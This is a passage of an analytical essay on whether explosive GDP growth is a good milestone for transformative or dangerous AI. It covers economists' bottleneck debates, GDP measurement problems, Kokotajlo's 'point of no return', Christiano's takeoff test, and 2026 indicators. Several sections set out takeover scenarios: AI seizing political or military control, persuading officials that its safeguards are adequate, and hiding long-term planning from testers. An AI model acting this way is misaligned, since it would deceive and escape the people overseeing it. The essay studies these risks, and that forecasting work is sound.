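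With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenth of tasks not improved, output can rise at most tenfold. If that rise took ten years, annual growth would be within Cotra's range and just short of Davidson's threshold, but over thirty years it would be only 8 per cent. The limit is higher if displaced workers move into the tasks that machines can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed this and found that output could rise a hundredfold in the same case. So a few tasks that machines can't do need not prevent a burst of explosive growth, but they would eventually end it, and slow automation could prevent it altogether.

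Jones also raised objections that an elasticity does not capture. More self-driving cars would not get people across town faster, and might slow them down. An AI physicist might still have to wait years for a larger particle collider. Pilots, doctors and the owners of old equipment would lobby against technology that made them obsolete. Davidson replied that much growth could come without new infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, so output per person would rise a hundredfold if everyone consumed what people with $1 million a year do. Reaching that level in 18 years would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. He also argued that if a single region allowed full automation, the others would have to follow or be left behind. Jones answered that poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which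 AI would not obviously fix. But he granted that 30 per cent growth was more plausible if it lasted only a decade or so. This brings him closer to Davidson than his review first suggests, since Davidson's estimate required such growth to last little more than a decade.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, they compared AI to nuclear weapons, which treaties have restrained only imperfectly, and noted that Britain failed to stop smugglers from exporting its industrial machinery. They thought there was enough land and energy for output to grow at least a hundredfold. They considered explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI could do nearly everything. Their case is strongest on physical limits, which they could calculate, and weaker on politics. They found almost no earlier technology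 with the potential to raise output tenfold, so they had little evidence of how hard governments would try to restrain one.

### Two calibrations from 2026

Two recent papers that model bottlenecks reach very different figures, mainly because they assume different speeds of automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) based the speed of automation on history. They found that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, nearly all the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. When they projected this process forward, growth rose slowly to at least 5 per cent a year. Output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

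Jones and Tonetti's model gives almost the same results for the first 75 years whether machines eventually do everything, which makes income infinite, or people always keep a few tasks. They warn in the draft that its numbers will probably change, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated. A more basic limitation is that they calibrated the model to past automation. Davidson had agreed that AI would not cause explosive growth if it only continued automation at the old pace.

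Charles Jones also worked on the other paper, which the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three possible speeds instead of deriving one from history, and calculates the results for 2030.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | AI adds less than half a point to yearly growth |
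| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth reaches 15% a year; nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

Korinek and colleagues attached no probabilities to their scenarios. In a survey of 10,980 American adults, the median answers were close to the "substantial" scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Korinek and colleagues call these effects transformative, although growth in this scenario is only half of Davidson's threshold.

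Growth might exceed the 15 per cent in the extreme scenario, because the model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways automated research could speed up further automation. As a result, research adds less than 1 per cent to labour productivity even in this scenario, which Korinek and colleagues regard as a likely underestimate. Their elasticity is 0.5, the same as in the middle row of the bottleneck table, so their results are compatible with much faster growth if machines later take over physical work too.

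### Would GDP record the change?

Errors in official statistics could hide 30 per cent growth from AI, though Erdil and Besiroglu thought this unlikely. Counting free online content, which the statistics are known to miss, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

The economist Philip Trammell (2025) raised a different problem in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, one that would remain even if statisticians made no mistakes. Real GDP growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by each good's share of spending. A good that becomes extremely abundant also becomes cheap, so it may have little weight in the average.

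His example has two goods, say food and a new invention. Each time the quantity of food doubles, one more unit of it is worth half as much to people. Every unit of the invention is worth the same as the one before.

| Period | Food | New good | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Grows 2% a year | Not yet invented | 2% |
| The next 14 years | Stays constant | Takes all the extra output | 30% |
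| Afterwards | Grows 100% a year | Stays constant | 1.5% |

By the end of the 14 years, people spend 66 times as much on the new good as on food. Food production then begins to double every year, but the price of food halves as it does, so food's share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100 per cent divided by 67, or 1.5 per cent a year. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would have grown by 100 per cent a year, even though everyone would have been worse off.

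In this example measured GDP growth does explode before it slows. To keep it low throughout, Trammell needed a succession of new goods, a case he developed in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). Suppose food production grows by 5 per cent a year, string quartets by 2.5 per cent and haircuts by 1.7 per cent, with each later invention growing more slowly still. The more goods people invent, the better off they are and the slower GDP grows. Trammell argued that real economies might behave this way because more goods mean fewer researchers working on each, and because producers of a new good are still learning how to make it. Books already follow a similar pattern. Anyone can have unlimited digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* for free, so readers spend their money on new books.

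Trammell also showed that real GDP can depend on the order of events. If people invent string quartets and later lose them, they end up with as much food as if quartets had never existed, but measured GDP is lower. Real GDP avoids this defect only if everyone has the same tastes and the rich divide their spending among goods in the same proportions as the poor. He concluded that prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse.

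In the comments on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel replied that this was still essentially the Baumol effect. He reworked the example with both goods available from the start and no automation, and growth still slowed, because people had come to want the good that was harder to produce. On this view, AI introduces no new problem, and past experience of GDP remains a reasonable guide. Riedel expected rapid growth as long as some people had goals that required ever more resources, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell was more doubtful about relying on the past, because GDP and prosperity may have risen together only because old and new goods happened to improve at similar rates.

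The disagreement matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because Trammell didn't regard his argument as a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thought AI was much more likely than not to push world growth above the 10 per cent a year that some East Asian countries sustained while catching up. But if his argument is right, AI could transform production while growth stayed at 2 per cent.

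Measuring everything at old prices would not solve the problem. Riedel noted that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and that at that price the nearly 10^21 transistors factories now make each year would be worth close to $10^24, about ten billion times world output. He suggested measuring particular physical changes of interest, such as rising energy use, directly. Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar point about military strength and chip production, which could grow explosively even if people's spending habits limited GDP growth.

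## Whether danger would wait for growth

Even if GDP recorded all of AI's effects on production, the figures could arrive too late to warn anyone. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in December 2020, and the first use of GDP he criticised was Cotra's definition of transformative AI. He wrote that people who worry about AI risk should care about the "point of no return", the time at which they lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. He expected this to be an extended period rather than a single day. It could come well before any visible disaster, for instance when a company finishes training a system it will later be unable to control.

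### Why the point of no return could come first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. Each would require certain AI abilities and would follow them after a delay. Since the abilities and the delays may differ, either event could come first, perhaps by years. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expected the two to coincide.

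That reasoning makes growth an unreliable guide, but it doesn't show which event is more likely to come first. For that, Kokotajlo relied on a list of scenarios. In one, an AI system takes political or military control before the economy speeds up. To accelerate the world economy, AI would have to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people, and firms would need years to build the factories and robots. But a single system could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Wars can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

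In another scenario, rival superpowers hoard their best AI. Growth could accelerate but doesn't, because most of the research is not for sale. Kokotajlo also thought that causing a catastrophe might be easier than speeding up growth. He wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy. He gave no source for "dozens", but the asymmetry is plausible, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and none of them knows how to triple world growth.

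A list like this shows that danger could come first but not how likely that is, and someone else could list as many ways for AI to raise output before it became dangerous. Kokotajlo called his arguments inconclusive and said that the point of no return might also come years after world growth accelerated to 9 per cent a year or more. In a later review of the post, he said that the point of no return would probably come before that acceleration.

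In the comments, Matthew Barnett, who later defended Cotra's forecast against Yudkowsky, gave a historical reason to expect a delay. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who wrote that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly restructuring and may at first have reduced output and productivity.

### European conquest and the date of the acceleration

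Kokotajlo's main precedent was European colonisation. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and coastal forts dominated the oceans. In Roodman's series, world output in 1700 was apparently still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo concluded that much of the world had passed its own point of no return before industrialisation made any economy grow quickly.

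One commenter objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The British population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. The growth rate of the world population doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 per cent a year, though the data are much weaker. The commenter suggested that the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the world plainly changing during the second doubling.

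Kokotajlo replied that an observer would have recognised a new pattern of growth only around 1700, when it was too late for the conquered. But he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, because growth would accelerate there first. World output is also a weaker guide to this period because war and epidemics killed most of the people of the Americas, which lowered output there just as conquerors were taking power.

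### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano expected growth to give more warning. In 2018 he proposed calling AI's rise to overwhelming influence, or "takeoff", slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, close to the bottom of Cotra's range, and the one-year doubling requires 100 per cent. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI, which would raise growth to perhaps 50 per cent a year. He thought the incredibly powerful AI would come years later.

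History mostly fits his expectation. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a general form of the test to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Output had nearly always doubled within 4*n* years before it first doubled within *n* years. The exceptions were the period from 4000 to 3000 BCE and probably the six thousand years before it, which include the beginnings of farming. By this test the industrial revolution was slow, but the agricultural revolution, which Open Philanthropy also uses as a comparison, probably was not. The data for that period are very sparse.

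Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow-moving institutions would stop AI from transforming the economy until some system was powerful enough to get around them. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little, because design already takes so little of the total time. He also doubted that slightly weaker AI would have only slightly weaker effects. A nuclear pile produces very little power until it passes the critical point, after which the reaction grows by itself. He thought AI that improves its own design could cross a similar threshold within a month or less.

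Christiano accepted one version of this. If people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds, he thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely. He also gave a calculation in reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI could improve steadily for years and still be too small a part of the economy to affect GDP until the end. He assumed AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from about 1 per cent to 100 per cent of human output, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth supplies the rest of the doubling.

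Tripling is roughly the dividing line. If AI output grew tenfold each year, it would be an eighth of human output when the one-year doubling began, and would have raised total output by only 12.5 per cent in the previous four years. Christiano, the leading defender of the growth test, expected several things to slow the process, including the need for more computers and the remaining advantages of people and machines working together. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, in which the economy would not complete a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling began, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. He put most of that probability on cases close to the line, and gave the most abrupt ones less than 10 per cent.

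Passing the test would not guarantee a warning either. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a second version of his essay, Kokotajlo imagined a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to change the economy but clever enough to persuade the government that its safeguards are adequate. Output doubles in four years only after the point of no return has passed. He wanted to define a slow takeoff by conditions before that point, such as whether people had learned from smaller failures and whether several groups had comparable AI.

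### The case for watching growth

Growth still has advantages as a milestone. Governments publish the figures regularly, and economists can roughly compare them with estimates for 1900 or 1700. The measure doesn't depend on how AI works, so it applies equally to one powerful agent and to thousands of specialised tools. People who disagree about much else in AI can still bet on it. Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else. That preference is reasonable for deciding what to worry about, but it is weaker for forecasting, because people can't learn from predictions they can't score.

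Another argument for expecting some acceleration in growth before AI becomes dangerous is that any task customers will pay for can add to output, whereas only a few abilities could threaten civilisation. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 per cent, and that these might well include enough tasks to cause a point of no return.

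The formula for bottlenecks suggests that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited machine output in 30 per cent of tasks would raise total output by at most 43 per cent if displaced workers did not move to other tasks. Spread over ten years and added to ordinary growth of 3 per cent, that is a little under 7 per cent a year. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining tasks, output could double, and growth would be between 10 and 11 per cent. These figures fall on either side of Kokotajlo's 9 per cent mark, so AI could automate nearly a third of all tasks without growth clearly passing that mark.

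Christiano further replied, according to Kokotajlo, that AI products might have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could put each generation to work in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

Growth of 30 per cent a year would also be dangerous whatever goals the AI systems had. A government that took five years to pass and enforce a law would be regulating an economy 3.7 times as large as the one it had studied. New weapons and concentrations of wealth could arrive faster than courts, elections or treaties could respond. Even someone who expects the point of no return to come before such growth has reason to prepare for these dangers.

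### What Cotra's condition repairs

Much of Kokotajlo's complaint is about delay, and Cotra's condition about profitable use already removes some of that delay. Even AI that a government keeps secret can meet her definition. Kokotajlo considered this much better than waiting for output to double in a year.

The condition does not address differences in ability. The adviser that costs a million dollars a day would be unprofitable in almost every job, so using it wherever it was profitable would hardly affect growth. It would not be transformative by Cotra's definition, even if it could take over a state.

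Her condition also gives up much of what makes growth attractive as a measure, because nobody can look up what growth would be under full use. Estimating it means deciding which jobs the software could do, at what cost, and how much the remaining tasks would limit output, the point on which Ben Jones and Davidson differed widely. So two economists could agree about everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it was transformative.

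### Growth and danger in late 2026

The latest figures show no explosive growth. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 as 3.1 per cent. AI already affects that figure. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that economies lifted by the AI investment boom were offsetting those hurt by the conflict in the Middle East. So far, the effect comes mainly from spending on chips and data centres. According to Hou (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Yicai, the IMF thought it was still unclear whether this extra demand would raise productivity.

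*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, offers a broader check by following 12 indicators that should move if AI starts to transform the economy. The lab fits a model to each indicator's history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulates how it might have behaved since. The lab counts a value above 95 per cent of the simulations as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence.

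| Grade on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

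The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Both indicators graded strong continued a rise that began years earlier, so they may reflect a cause that predates recent AI. Interest rates could signal transformation earlier than output, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Rates were high, but not decisively outside their historical range.

Meanwhile, AI can now do things that could cause serious harm. On 5 December 2026, a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government and were moving their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi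 and Kay (2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

The cryptographic discovery supports the central part of Kokotajlo's argument. AI models gained an ability that could expose private communications on a large scale while the world economy was growing at 3.1 per cent. The companies found this ability by testing their models, and growth figures did not reveal it. But the discovery is not evidence that a point of no return has passed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, replacement standards already exist, and defenders have time to adopt them.

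The episode doesn't refute Christiano either. He expected AI to be widely useful before it was overwhelmingly powerful, and an investment boom large enough to affect the IMF's forecasts fits that. His test can't be settled until output has doubled in four years or in one. Growth of 3.1 per cent means that transformative AI in Davidson's wording hasn't arrived yet, but it could already exist in Cotra's, because the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased and nobody knows how much growth they would bring if fully used.

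### Milestones closer to the danger

A growth milestone can miss a danger that comes without growth, such as a small group using a secret AI system to seize control of a nuclear-armed state. It can also signal danger when there is little. Suppose cheap, specialised robots took over farming, building and transport, and world output grew by 20 per cent a year, but the robots couldn't make plans or do research. They would be transformative by Cotra's definition and would put many people out of work, but they would pose little risk of taking control. A false alarm would waste a grantmaker's money, but missing a danger is worse if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because it may then be too late to act.

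Open Philanthropy's staff used several other milestones in later work. In an October 2024 list of their writings, Open Philanthropy described transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter civilisation, without mentioning a growth rate. It added that it had no institutional view on AI.

Karnofsky's PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement, describes a cause of growth instead of growth itself. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky argued that such AI could bring explosive scientific progress because the systems could copy themselves and design better versions. He also warned that training by trial and error might give them aims their designers never intended or noticed, and that they might invent devastating biological weapons or robot armies, which people could misuse too. In his summary of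 Cotra's forecast for Cold Takes, he used PASTA as the target instead of a growth rate.

A definition based on PASTA would cover dangerous research before the resulting products went on sale. But full automation of research may be too late a threshold. An AI system that did 90% of weapons research would not meet it, and neither would one that was superhuman only at persuasion.

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. His median estimate was three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than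 about four months and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. He had also considered timing the rise in economic growth from 5 per cent to 30 per cent, but rejected this measure because AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on GDP.

The starting point would be a large economic event. People earn about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so automating 20 per cent of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought that by the end point AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. The measure gives gradual notice between those points, which PASTA does not. It is hard to apply, though, because nobody has a full list of cognitive tasks and AI will create new ones. An average can also hide progress on the tasks that matter most. Davidson allowed that AI research might be much easier to automate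 than other work, in which case AI could be doing most AI research by the time it could do 20 per cent of tasks in general. He acknowledged that he could not use his framework to predict when AI would become superhuman at deception or understand its own situation, although both might correlate with the share of tasks automated.

Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, defined the AI systems that concerned him by the properties that would make them dangerous. In his work on existential risk from power-seeking AI, these systems outperform the best people at tasks that confer significant power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do by gaining power over people. This definition would include the million-dollar adviser and exclude the farming robots, so it avoids both errors that can result from using a growth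 milestone.

Some of Carlsmith's properties are hard to test for. Testers can measure how well a model writes code or finds flaws in encryption, but they would find it much harder to establish whether it plans over long periods or understands the value of power, especially if it has reason to hide this. The properties also describe AI that might seek power for itself, so they leave out tools that are dangerous only when people misuse them. A program that broke encryption on command, with no plans of its own, would not qualify, even if a hostile government used it to read secret communications around the world.
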